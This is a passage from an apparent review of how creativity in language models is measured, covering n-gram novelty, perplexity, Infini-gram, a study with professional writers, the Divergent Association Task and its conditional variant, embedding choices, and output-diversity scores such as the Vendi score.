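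This procedure ignores word order. "The dog bit the old man" and "the old man bit the dog" contain the same words, so the distance between them is zero and one would count as a copy of the other. Near-verbatim matching catches light rewording but misses some differences in meaning.

### What the index showed in 2024

Lu and colleagues compared professional and historical authors with five models of the time, including GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat. Each model continued a human text from its opening sentence. With exact matching, the human texts scored higher than the models' texts by 52.2% in novels, 31.1% in poems and 115.3% in speeches, an average of 66.2%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

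These models are now several generations old, so the result is no substitute for a comparison with current models. Lu and colleagues also deliberately chose accomplished writers, so the result does not show that people in general outscore models.

Because any text in the corpus scores zero, they also had to deal with human texts that were already on the web. For the poems and speeches, they removed web pages that copied, quoted or appeared to cite the work. This was necessary, but removing pages can only raise a score, and they did it only for the human texts, so it may account for some of the human lead in poems and speeches. It can't explain the lead in novels, because the novels were published after the corpus was collected and didn't need this step.

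In novel-writing, allowing near-verbatim matches widened the human lead from 52.2% to 102.5%. This suggests that many of the models' longer phrases were new in wording but close to existing text in content. However, *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* reports that verbatim and near-verbatim matching gave similar results on its own data.

Lu and colleagues also measured three models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer. The index fell by 30.1% with exact matching, but by only 8.9% when near-verbatim matches also counted. They suggest the models learned a style people like, which made their wording more uniform.

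GPT-4 was harder to score because its training data ran about two years past the end of the corpus and included private material, so phrases it had learned could look new. Lu and colleagues had three other models write a new corpus and compared all the texts with that instead. Human novels scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4's.

A corpus written by language models will contain many phrases that language models favour, as Lu and colleagues expected, so using it for comparison gives human writing an advantage. The result shows that GPT-4 wrote more like other models than novelists did, but not how much of GPT-4's wording had appeared in earlier human writing, which was the original question.

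They also found that classic literature scored 13.8% higher than books published in 2023, and suggested that its themes, techniques and rich language may be the reason. A simpler explanation is that English has changed. Sentences like Dickens's are rare on the modern web, and would be even if all Victorians had written that way.

### Perplexity as surprise

The second approach needs no search. Perplexity summarises the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens of a text:

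perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model assigns the four words in "the cold water shone" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model was roughly as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words.

Replacing the last word with one that has a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity to about 11. The new word could be "prayed", which a poet might have chosen with care, or "shoen", a typing error. If the two have the same probability, they give the same perplexity.

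A word's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that word, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. The name makes it easy to read surprisal as surprise in the ordinary sense. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, uses a text's negative log-likelihood as the surprise component when training models to be more creative. At best this measures unlikelihood, which is only one of Boden's three kinds of surprise.

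Engineers have long treated low perplexity as a sign of fluent text, and *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* concludes that perplexity reflects fluency rather than novelty. High perplexity can therefore mean that the writing is original or that it is bad. In the short-story ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected, stories with higher perplexity tended to get slightly lower marks from human readers.

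Another problem is that averaging hides a few improbable words in a long text. In the four-word example, one improbable word quadrupled the perplexity. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same change would raise it by about 0.6%. A story may owe its reputation to a few sentences, but its perplexity will mostly reflect the rest.

Surprisal does better on single words. In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) compared it with people's judgements of how novel a metaphor is. "Attack an argument" is a conventional metaphor, listed in dictionaries, while "the arrested water shone and danced" is a novel one. On ratings of more than 15,000 metaphorical words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation, the correlations were moderate, ranging from about .31 to .42. People tended to find less probable words more novel.

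The correlation also depended on which model did the scoring. It was highest, at .42, for the smallest version of GPT-2 and fell to .31 for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a larger model. Better language models therefore measured novelty less well on these texts. One possible reason is that a larger model has learned more unusual phrases than any human rater has read. On two smaller sets of sentences, one written by linguists and one by GPT-4o, the trend reversed, so there is no general rule for choosing a model.

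None of these comparisons tests whether surprisal separates good metaphors from nonsense, which is harder to do. Momen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Paolo Pedinotti and colleagues that included nonsensical metaphors along with conventional and novel ones. BERT, an earlier language model, gave the novel metaphors lower probabilities than the conventional ones, but its probabilities did not clearly separate the novel metaphors from the nonsensical ones.

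### Infini-gram: a probability from counting

The reference set for a perplexity score is the text the scoring model learned from, which nobody can inspect through the probabilities. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by calculating the probability of the next word directly from a corpus.

Older models of this type used a fixed number of preceding words, usually no more than four. Infini-gram uses as many as it can. It finds the longest run of words, ending just before the next word, that occurs anywhere in the corpus. Then it calculates:

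P(next word) = (times the run occurs followed by that word) / (times the run occurs)

To score "home" after "the moon is following us", the program first searches the corpus for all five words. If the corpus lacks that phrase, the program drops "the", then "moon", searching again each time. If "is following us" occurs 40 times and "home" comes next in 10 of them, the probability is 10/40, or 0.25. Combining the probabilities of all the words in an expression gives a perplexity based on the corpus, which anyone can search if it is public.

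Liu and colleagues compared human-written documents with a corpus of 360 billion tokens. At the median position in a document, the six preceding tokens had appeared together in the corpus. At more than half of all positions, the preceding tokens had only one continuation in the corpus, and the human writer had used it in about 75% of those cases. People evidently reuse short sequences often, even when they are saying something new.

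The program stops shortening the run as soon as it finds a match, even if the next word never follows that match. In the three-sentence corpus, "is following us" occurs once and "home" never comes after it, so "home" gets a probability of zero and the perplexity is infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed these probabilities with those of an ordinary language model before computing perplexity.

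Saakyan and colleagues computed it from the counts alone and don't explain how they handled zeros. The most novel expressions have counts of zero, so whatever value replaced the zeros helps determine which expressions rank highest.

### Asking professional writers

Saakyan and colleagues examined whether expressions with high n-gram novelty are the ones skilled readers find creative. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker*. Two models, OLMo and the newer, larger OLMo-2, each wrote 25 passages in the style of the original authors, based on one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* passages. The researchers chose these models because their training data is public, so they could search the text each model had learned from.

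Twenty-six professional writers, most of them recruited through leading American writing programmes, annotated the passages, with three writers reading each passage closely. They judged whether short expressions in the passage made sense on their own, fit the context, and were novel, meaning unusual, surprising or original. An expression counted as creative only if the same writer answered yes to all three. This is close to the standard definition of creativity, with appropriateness split into sense and fit. The writers made 8,618 such annotations, including those from a small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

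Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to be judged creative. Each one-standard-deviation increase in log perplexity multiplied the odds of a "creative" verdict by about 1.96. Yet about 91% of the annotations in the most novel quarter did not mark the expression as creative, and about a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer found creative had below-average perplexity.

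The phrase "knowing that he wouldn't" is an example of the second mismatch. Its four ordinary words have very low n-gram novelty, but a writer found it creative because it was surprisingly blunt and gave an insight into a character's mind. GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" shows the opposite mismatch. The expression containing it was among the most novel in the data but did not fit its context.

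### What the 91% means

The 91% is weak evidence against the measure without the base rate, the share of all expressions that writers found creative. If writers call very few expressions creative, they will reject most of those in any group, however good the measure that picked them.

Saakyan and colleagues do not state how often expressions were called creative overall, but their statistical model allows an estimate. For a typical writer reading human text, it gives an expression of average novelty about a 3.6% chance of being called creative. The chance rises to only about 6.8% for an expression one standard deviation more novel.

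In the second estimate, each expression counts once, and it counts as creative if at least one writer called it creative. This gives 605 creative expressions. The most novel quarter contained 1,384 expressions, so there must have been about 5,500 in total, which makes the base rate roughly 11%, compared with 21% in the most novel quarter.

The same figures show how well any measure could have done:

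| How the top quarter is chosen | Share of it that no writer found creative |
| --- | --- |
| At random | about 89% |
| By n-gram novelty | 79% |
| By a perfect measure | about 56% |

Even a perfect measure would have filled more than half of the top quarter of its ranking with uncreative expressions, because there were too few creative ones. N-gram novelty's improvement over chance was a little less than a third of what a perfect measure would have achieved. It is a real signal of creativity, but far too weak to justify calling a particular expression creative.

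Novelty works better as a rough filter. About 8% of the creative expressions fell in the least novel quarter, which implies that about 3.5% of the expressions in that quarter were creative, a sixth of the rate in the most novel quarter. Someone searching a long text for them would save time by starting with the most novel quarter, but would miss about half of the creative phrases by stopping there.

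The way the study chose expressions for rating probably exaggerates the link between novelty and creativity, and undercounts creative expressions in ordinary wording. A program selected about half of the expressions, using a separate count of novel n-grams, and writers had to answer the three questions about these. They could also highlight other expressions they found creative, and the analysis treated the rest as not creative. An expression in plain words was therefore often counted as creative only if a writer noticed it without being prompted.

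Second, the writers seldom agreed on what was novel. They marked about 7% of the rated expressions as novel, or roughly 600 annotations spread over 589 different expressions. In nearly every case, only one of the writers who rated an expression called it novel. Saakyan and colleagues report a high agreement coefficient, 0.78, but writers can agree that often by leaving most expressions unmarked. No automatic score could match three readers who disagree with each other, so some of the 91% reflects differences in taste rather than a failure of the measure.

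### Novelty and fit in machine text

The study's other main finding is that expressions with higher n-gram novelty fitted their context less often in the OLMo passages. For each standard deviation increase in novelty, the odds of fitting were about 16% lower for OLMo and 38% lower for OLMo-2. The human passages showed no detectable relation between novelty and fit.

As novelty rose, the share of expressions that fit dropped more for OLMo-2, the better model. At average novelty, its expressions fit slightly more often than those from the *New Yorker*, but they fell behind as novelty increased. The absolute changes were small because writers accepted most expressions. For a typical writer, the statistical model estimates that about 1.3% of OLMo-2's expressions don't fit at average novelty, and 2.0% don't fit at one standard deviation above average.

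A plausible explanation is that the human writers chose uncommon wording on purpose, while the models sometimes produced it because random sampling picked an unlikely token. The study didn't test this. If this explanation is right, an n-gram score doesn't mean the same thing for human and machine text, because a high score in machine text is partly a sign of error.

The follow-up suggests but doesn't establish that the problem extends beyond small open models. The odds of being called creative were about half as high for expressions by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human ones. The models' more novel expressions also seemed to fit less well, but this trend was not statistically significant. Each model contributed only five passages, and the novelty scores were approximate because the models' training data is private.

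### New ideas in old words

Even with better estimates, n-gram novelty would be an unreliable measure of original ideas, because wording and ideas can vary separately. When the physician John Snow argued in 1849 that cholera spreads through drinking water, the idea was new and important, but he could have stated it in familiar phrases. A mistyped word or an invented serial number can be new wording with no idea in it. A retelling of the plot of *Hamlet* in fresh language will also score well, although the plot is four centuries old.

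A new idea usually requires a new sentence, since otherwise someone would have stated it before, although "knowing that he wouldn't" shows that an old string can have a new effect in a new place. This doesn't justify using n-gram novelty to measure originality. Almost every sequence of twelve words is new, as Lu and colleagues found when they chose their range, so novelty at the length of a sentence hardly distinguishes one text from another. Texts do differ in novelty at shorter lengths, but a new idea can consist entirely of old fragments.

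*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* tests the Creativity Index on 573 unconventional solutions to practical problems, such as using objects for purposes they weren't designed for. The researchers paired these with conventional solutions and rephrased both kinds in a consistent style, so that they differed in their ideas but not much in how they were written. The index averaged 0.76 for the unconventional solutions and 0.75 for the conventional ones.

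This is expected of a measure of wording and isn't a fault in the index itself. Rarity scoring of uses for a brick partly avoids the problem because a scorer first merges answers that express the same idea. Looking up strings skips that step. Near-verbatim matching restores a little of it by matching similarly worded phrases, but two people can describe the same idea in almost entirely different words.

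In poetry and some fiction, the wording is a large part of what readers value, so n-gram novelty is more relevant there than in science or engineering. But the Saakyan study found only a weak link between n-gram novelty and creativity, even though it used literary fiction, which should have suited the measure well.

### Detecting copying

These objections don't apply to the original use of n-gram lookup. If a model's output shares a run of thirty words with a web page, those words are not new, and nobody has to judge the text's quality or agree on a definition of creativity to establish that. The evidence is also easy to check, because the program can display the matching page.

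These measures support several findings about copying. Lu and colleagues found that machine-written novels were closer than human ones to a small number of existing documents. When they restricted the search to the 50 best-matching documents for each text, matches of five words or more covered about 67% of the words in the machine-written novels and 43% in the human ones. Liu and colleagues found that text from models that always chose the most likely next token matched longer stretches of the corpus than human writing did, and that this effect was slightly stronger in larger models.

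A match is stronger evidence than the lack of one. But Lu and colleagues point out that a match doesn't prove the model memorised that particular page, since the same phrase may occur in many documents, including some outside the corpus. If the program finds no match, the source may be missing from the corpus, or the text may be a translation or a thorough paraphrase.

Saakyan and colleagues used this kind of lookup themselves. Before the study, they searched the OLMo training data for long sequences from each *New Yorker* passage to make sure that the story was not in it. The search service was unstable and missed two passages, which they later discovered were in the data and removed from the analysis.

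## Creativity as distance between meanings

A search for matching phrases misses the same idea in different words, so another group of proxies tries to compare meanings. These measures grew out of a theory of how people think. One of them, the Divergent Association Task (DAT), has become a common creativity test for language models.

### From remote associations to a number

In 1962 the American psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed that creative thinking joins remotely associated ideas. As Schapiro and colleagues summarise his theory, someone with a "steep" hierarchy of associations thinks of little beyond a few strong, stereotyped associates of a word such as "table". For someone with a "flat" hierarchy, many associates are about equally strong, so remote ones are more likely to come to mind. Mednick added that a person with a steep hierarchy could still be creative if their usual associates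 were unlike other people's.

Testing this theory requires a measure of how remote two ideas are, and embeddings provide one. Most of these studies use GloVe embeddings, which are computed from counts of which words occur near each other in 840 billion tokens of web text. Each word gets a list of 300 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle is wider than that. Semantic distance is one minus this cosine. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar sentences, so they are closer together than "cat" and "thimble".

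"Remote" has a slightly different meaning here. Mednick meant far apart in a person's mind, whereas the cosine measures how differently people use two words on the web.

Forward flow, which Kurt Gray and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how far a train of thought moves in meaning from what came before. A person starts from a seed word and writes a chain in which each word follows from the previous one. A program calculates each new word's average distance in meaning from all the earlier words, then averages the results over the chain. In an example from Schapiro and colleagues, "rock" leads through "beach", "sand" and "hourglass" to "time" and "clock". Each step is ordinary, but "clock" is far in meaning from "rock". Among people, forward flow correlates with scores on the Alternative Uses Task (AUT) at about .43 to .49.

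Researchers also score AUT answers by the distance in meaning between the object and the proposed use, so they don't have to count how many people gave each answer. They still have to check that answers make sense, since a nonsensical use, such as feeding a cardboard box to a car, would probably score as distant. This method also has the length bias that appeared in the experiment with human–AI pairs, because the program combines the embeddings of all the words in an answer and each extra word can shift the result. The DAT avoids this bias by asking for single words.

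### Scoring the DAT

Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, introduced the test and gave it to 8,914 people. The score is the average distance over all pairs of words, multiplied by 100:

DAT score = 100 × average of (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)) over all pairs of words wᵢ and wⱼ

Suppose a list has only three words, and the cosines of the three pairs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8, so the score is 80.

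Test-takers write ten nouns, but the standard program scores only the first seven valid ones, which make 21 pairs. A list with a few misspelled words can therefore still be scored.

A list of seven words can score at most about 117, although published accounts give the theoretical range as 0 to 200. Two words could score 200 because their vectors can point in opposite directions, but seven vectors can't all be opposite to each other. If each vector has length 1 and the average cosine between pairs is c, the squared length of their sum is 7 + 42c. A squared length can't be negative, so c is at least −1/6, which gives the maximum of about 117. A list of unrelated words, whose vectors are all at right angles to each other, scores 100, only about 17 points below the maximum.

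The reference set is also unusual, because the program compares each word only with the others on the same list. Olson and colleagues present this as an advantage over traditional scores, which are relative to a particular sample and make international comparisons difficult. The disadvantage is that the score doesn't penalize a word for being a common answer. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the 55 models Schapiro and colleagues tested, and at a temperature of 1.0 it put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

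### What a high score means in a person

According to Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021), DAT scores correlated with established creativity measures at least as strongly as those measures did with each other. This is a modest standard because, as *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* points out, creativity measures don't correlate strongly with each other.

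DAT scores also rise with performance on insight problems and analytical problems. The correlation with analytical problems is a concern, because a test of creativity should not depend much on general reasoning or vocabulary. A large vocabulary presumably makes it easier to think of unusual words such as "thimble".

The evidence linking the DAT to creative achievement is weaker, and it is indirect, relying on the AUT. The highest correlations that Schapiro and colleagues cite are .51 between the DAT and the AUT, and .22 between the AUT and self-reported achievement. If the DAT were related to achievement only through what it shares with the AUT, the expected correlation would be at most the product of these figures, about .11, which would account for around 1% of the variation in achievement between people. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the DAT may capture something relevant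 that the AUT misses.

Olson told the press that the task measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity". McGill University's *Measuring creativity, one word at a time* (2021) likewise describes it as measuring one aspect of creative potential. But the title of the original paper says without qualification that the test predicts "creativity", and the test's website says that it measures verbal creativity in under four minutes. Most people who encounter the test will read a title or a headline rather than the interview.

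### Language models and 100,000 people

The largest comparison of people and models on the DAT is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, published in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026. The researchers used lists from 100,000 people, split equally between men and women and across five age groups. About 80% came from the United States. All of them came to the DAT website after hearing about the study in the news, on social media or from someone they knew, so people who enjoy such tests are probably overrepresented.

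The main comparison covered nine models, each of which wrote 500 lists. Only GPT-4 scored significantly above the human average. Google's GeminiPro was statistically level with people. Anthropic's Claude 3, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, and the open models Vicuna, Pythia, StableLM and RedPajama scored lower. Newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-4-turbo scored lower than the older GPT-4, and the much smaller Vicuna beat some larger models.

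Most of these models were already old when the article appeared, because the researchers had posted the first version in May 2024. They later added models released up to June 2025. Several of those scored above the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people. The abstract describes this as a ceiling that current models fail to surpass.

The comparison with the top half is not quite fair to the models, because the researchers selected the human lists with the best scores but averaged all of each model's lists. If human scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 6.4, as in Olson's data, the top half will average about 5 points above the mean for all people, and the top tenth about 11 points above it. Some people are in those groups because they happened to write one high-scoring list.

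The ceiling probably no longer holds in any case. GPT-5.4 averaged 91.7 with GloVe scoring in tests by Schapiro and colleagues. Two large human samples averaged 78.4 and 80.9, and their top halves would average roughly 84 to 86 under the same assumption. The comparison isn't exact, since the prompt for GPT-5.4 left out the usual ban on specialised vocabulary, and a stricter judge might have rejected "quasar".

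*Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* covers 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an average gain of about 1.5 points, and the gains shrank among the largest models. The paper concludes that size alone may not keep improving divergent creativity. However, some of the flattening may come from the test, because scores have little room to rise above 100 and must level off eventually.

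### Changing the score without changing the model

Raising the temperature of GPT-4 from 0.5 to 1.5 increased its DAT score. At the highest setting it averaged 85.6, higher than the scores of 72% of the people tested, and it repeated words less often. Nakajima and colleagues found no consistent trend across 15 models, with some scoring higher as temperature rose and others scoring lower.

In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, adding a strategy to the prompt also changed the scores. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored higher when told to vary the etymology, or historical origins, of their words. They scored lower when told to rely on opposite meanings, because opposites such as "light" and "darkness" occur in similar sentences and so have similar embeddings. The researchers suggest that people may use such strategies too, perhaps without noticing. If so, a person's score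 depends partly on whether they happen to use a good strategy.

Human averages also vary from study to study. They were 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, 78.4 in Olson's data and 80.86 among the 26,585 people in the study of model size. The samples and scoring differed. The first study scored all the appropriate words that people gave, while the last scored all ten. The averages span almost 4 points, so a model that averages 79 would score above the human average in the first study and below it in the last.

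The paper comparing LLMs with 100,000 people defines "LLM creativity" narrowly, as the ability to produce sets of highly dissimilar words and, in stories, to combine diverse ideas. Yet its discussion section concludes that current AI systems are unlikely to replace people in the most demanding creative roles. That may be true, but lists of nouns are poor evidence for it. Scoring above the human average is no better evidence that models are "more creative."

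### Distance in haikus and stories

The same study measured distance in longer texts using divergent semantic integration (DSI). DSI averages the distances between the embeddings of the words in a text, so a story about a lighthouse, a tax audit and a wedding will score higher than one about only a lighthouse. The embeddings come from BERT, which takes the surrounding sentence into account, so "bank" has a different embedding in a story about rivers than in one about money. In earlier research, DSI correlated strongly with people's ratings of how creative short narratives were.

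Human-written haikus and film synopses scored higher on DSI than those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers noticed that the words in the human haikus were further in meaning from the word "nature", the traditional subject of haikus, so people may have scored higher partly because they kept less strictly to the form. DSI doesn't measure appropriateness, so it can't show whether this makes their haikus more creative or merely worse as haikus.

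### Scoring well without being creative

No model family that Nakajima and colleagues tested scored higher than nouns drawn at random from WordNet, since unrelated words have small cosines between their embeddings. For this comparison they replaced GloVe with SBERT, which is designed to embed whole sentences, because GloVe tends to inflate distances for rare words.

The random draw has an unfair advantage, though. The DAT's instructions forbid specialised vocabulary, while WordNet contains many technical terms. The researchers excluded phrases, proper names and numerals from the draw but mention no filter for technical nouns. A random draw from ordinary nouns would be a better comparison. It might still score well, since "spoon", "justice" and "volcano" are ordinary words with little in common.

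Nakajima and colleagues also asked the models for ten words that maximise the DAT score. Most model families scored higher than with the usual instructions, which suggests that the models had learned something about the test from their training text. The researchers call this a non-creative baseline because it optimises the test directly. That label is debatable, since a person who understood the scoring might also write a better list, and few would call that cheating. The prompt dropped the vocabulary rules too, so some of the gain may have come from words the original instructions forbid.

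The greedy algorithm of Schapiro and colleagues is the purest case of choosing words for their distance in meaning. It starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average cosine similarity to those already chosen. Its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.9 over 120 runs.

The human average of 78.4 uses GloVe embeddings alone, because the original study published only final scores and not the words. The algorithm's 94.1 and the language models' 81.1 average the results from three sets of embeddings, so they are not on the same scale as the human figure. With GloVe alone, and over a wider range of temperatures, the 55 models average about 84.5, and 53 of them score above the human average. The reported gap of 2.7 points between models and people is therefore probably too small.

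The algorithm can look up the distance between any two words. Language models can't, according to the comparison with 100,000 people, so their scores still reflect something they learned about words. The algorithm shows that a high score doesn't require creativity, but it doesn't show how the models get their scores.

Some of the models that beat the human average are hard to think of as creative. Llama 3.2 1B, which has only about a billion parameters, averaged 81.2. An early version of Mistral 7B had the same average, but it used only 15 different words in 40 lists and put "apple" in every one, so it was in effect repeating one good list.

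### Why the DAT can work in people

Someone who has just written "cat" will tend to think of "dog" or "mouse" next. To do well, they have to reject these words and find others that "cat" didn't suggest. With no time limit, people in one study took a little over two minutes on average to write ten nouns. *What Enables Novel Thoughts?* calls the ability to produce concepts unrelated to the previous ones "dissociative ability". If people with flat hierarchies can reach remote words more easily, as Mednick's theory implies, a high score is indirect evidence of how someone's associations are organised.

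This evidence depends on how the person came up with the words. Anyone could get an excellent score by picking ten words at random from a dictionary, but that score would not measure creativity. The instructions therefore tell people to think of the words on their own and not just look at objects around them. Researchers have given language models the same instruction, although the part about surroundings does not apply to them.

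A random draw has no associations to resist and the greedy algorithm finds distant words easily, so neither faces the difficulty that makes the test informative in people. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that a language model could reach a high score by recalling a memorised list, by running something like the greedy algorithm internally, or by using a general capacity for distant association. They would expect only the last to help with creative work. Because the score is the same in all three cases, telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how well DAT scores predict performance on creative tasks across many models.

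Even in people, the test measures only half of what Mednick's theory requires. *What Enables Novel Thoughts?* distinguishes dissociative ability from associative combination, the ability to form reasonable associations between seemingly unrelated concepts. A test-taker who writes "thimble" and "volcano" has found two distant ideas but has not connected them.

### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues designed the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT) to make appropriateness part of the test again. The model gets a cue word and must name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but still associated with the cue, so random nouns would no longer be a good answer. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole, difference, separation, aggregate, coalition, relationship and inclusion.

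The program computes two numbers from the first seven valid words. Novelty is the ordinary DAT score. Appropriateness is the average closeness of the words to the cue:

appropriateness = 100 × average of (1 + cos(cue, wᵢ)) over the words wᵢ

A word at right angles to the cue contributes 100, and closer words contribute more. The researchers used 539 cues and compared each model's appropriateness with that of random nouns. A model passed this gate if its average was higher by a statistically significant margin. The CDAT score of a model that passed was its average novelty.

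All 15 models passed at every temperature. Smaller, faster models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, generally had the highest CDAT scores, while larger models, such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to stay closer to the cue and vary their words less. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that scaling and alignment training, which teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harmful output, push models towards safe and predictable answers. They call this a hypothesis because the models differ in many other ways.

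Because every model passed the gate, appropriateness had no effect on the ranking. A model whose words were only loosely related to the cue could rank above one whose words followed it closely, since it is easier to choose varied words when ignoring the cue. The gate was also very easy to pass. With about 500 lists on each side, a model would usually pass if its words were just a quarter of a standard deviation closer to the cue than random nouns were, and the weakest model's words were about 2.5 standard deviations closer. The finding that small models are more creative therefore largely reflects novelty.

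Both large and small models were among those that no other model beat on both numbers. The researchers also measured how far each model exceeded a simple trade-off between the two numbers. The results were mixed, with a slight advantage for the larger models.

Nor does the pattern hold among newer OpenAI models. In the tests by Schapiro and colleagues, which used 50 cues, the smallest version scored lowest in two of three generations, and in the third it was almost level with the full-size model:

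| Generation | Full-size model | Mini | Nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 | 69.8 | 68.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 63.2 |

The gate had a larger effect in these tests, which went up to a temperature of 2.0. About ten of the 55 models failed it at one or more temperatures, and their novelty was higher when the failed results were included. A DAT-style score alone would have rewarded these models for responses that strayed from the cue.

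### Closeness to the cue as a stand-in for fit

The CDAT uses one cosine to measure novelty and another to measure appropriateness, and the second use has had less scrutiny. Cosine similarity measures how strongly two words are associated, not whether an answer makes sense or is useful. These overlap when the task is to name associated words, but not completely. "Hourglass" is a good answer to the cue "rock" for someone who thinks of sand, but it would probably score lower than the obvious "boulder". The appropriateness score is highest for the most conventional associates, so it penalises the remote but sensible connections that Mednick's theory was about.

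The two numbers also constrain each other. Suppose every word on a list has a cosine of 0.4 with the cue and the words have nothing else in common. Any two words then have a cosine of 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4), so the novelty score is 84. If the cosines with the cue rise to 0.6, novelty falls to 64. Words that differ from the cue in opposing ways can score somewhat higher on novelty, but seven words that are all very close to the cue can't be far from each other. Part of the trade-off between novelty and appropriateness is therefore geometric and would appear whatever the models had learned in training.

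Such a rough measure may work best as a minimum standard. Nakajima and colleagues cite a 2018 study by David Heinen and Dan Johnson in which people produced verbs in response to nouns. Random answers were the most novel and least appropriate, common answers were the reverse, and creative answers lay in between. If so, being closer to the cue is better only up to a point. But then which models score best depends on where the minimum is set, and Nakajima and colleagues acknowledge that how to set it is an open question.

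Human judgements could help to set it, but the paper's human data are lists people wrote, not ratings of the models' words. Eleven people from the researchers' circle, none of them native English speakers, supplied 99 usable lists for 70 cues. For the 29 cues that two people answered, the appropriateness scores of their lists agreed modestly (.34, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the novelty scores did not agree at all (−.03). The researchers treat the comparison with people as exploratory, which seems right.

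### Rare words and the choice of embedding

A semantic distance depends on the embeddings used to compute it. GloVe derives a word's vector from the words that appear near it in text, and it has few examples of rare words, so lists of uncommon nouns can look more diverse than they are. Nakajima and colleagues found that rarer words raised DAT scores computed with GloVe more than those computed with SBERT at every temperature. The two embeddings still ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of .73. The effect of rare words also matters for the earlier results with prompts, because asking a model to vary etymology or maximise the score may simply lead it to choose rarer words.

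On the CDAT, GloVe, SBERT and fastText, another set of word embeddings, produced very similar rankings of the models by novelty, with correlations of .87 to .96. BERT's ranking did not correlate significantly with the others (−.07 to .28), probably because its embeddings crowd into a few directions, which distorts the angles between them. The words were identical in every case, so using only BERT would have changed which models came out as the most creative.

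DSI, the measure for stories and haikus, also uses embeddings from BERT. BERT may be suitable here, since DSI uses words in context, and earlier researchers chose the BERT layers whose scores agreed best with human ratings of short narratives. But people wrote those narratives, and the researchers who applied DSI to GPT-4's stories say its validity for machine-written text still needs investigation.

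## Variety across many outputs

A model can earn a high creativity score by giving the same good answer every time, as GPT-5.4 did on the DAT by putting "quasar" in nearly every list. Schapiro and colleagues distinguish "point creativity", the ability to connect distant concepts in one response, from "distributional creativity", the ability to give distinct responses when asked repeatedly. None of the word tests they tried significantly predicted how varied a model's answers were.

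People use "creative" for both properties, but a writer can have either without the other. Suppose four writers each submit ten plots:

| | Plots unlike existing stories | Clichéd plots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten alike | Ada tells one brilliant plot ten times | Dev tells one cliché ten times |
| All ten different | Cleo tells ten different brilliant plots | Bruno tells ten different clichés |

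Output diversity is how much an AI system's answers differ when people ask it the same thing repeatedly. It is separate from originality, which compares a single answer with existing work. Suppose Ada writes original plots that resemble each other, Bruno writes familiar but varied plots, and Cleo writes plots that are both original and varied. A magazine that needs one story should ask Ada or Cleo, and a reader who judges one plot from each writer can't distinguish the two. Comparing each writer's plots with each other would reveal that Ada's are less varied, but it wouldn't distinguish Bruno from Cleo.

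### Four measures on four metaphors

Suppose someone asks a model four times for a metaphor about time and gets these answers:

1. Time is a river.
2. Time is a river.
3. Time flows like a stream.
4. Time is a thief.

Most readers would count two ideas.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the answers divided by the total number of n-grams. These answers contain 13 two-word sequences, of which 8 are different, so distinct-2 is 8/13, or about 0.62.

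Average pairwise embedding distance applies the DAT's semantic distance to whole answers. Suppose the cosine similarity is 1 between the identical answers, 0.9 between river and stream, and 0.7 between the thief and each of the others. Subtracting each pair's similarity from 1 gives six distances of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which average about 0.18.

Friedman and Dieng introduced a third measure in *The Vendi Score* (2022). A program makes a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers, divides every entry by the number of answers, and computes the table's eigenvalues. These are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how evenly the answers spread over independent directions of meaning. The score is:

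Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues

As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains, the result is an effective number of different answers. It is 1 if all the answers are identical and equals the number of answers if they are completely dissimilar. For the four metaphors, the eigenvalues are about 0.87, 0.10, 0.03 and 0, which gives a score of 1.6.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) counts answers that differ in a way that matters to a user. It treats two answers as equivalent unless someone who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names is a repeat. It identifies equivalent answers with a classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs. If the classifier works as intended, it will find two different answers among the four metaphors.

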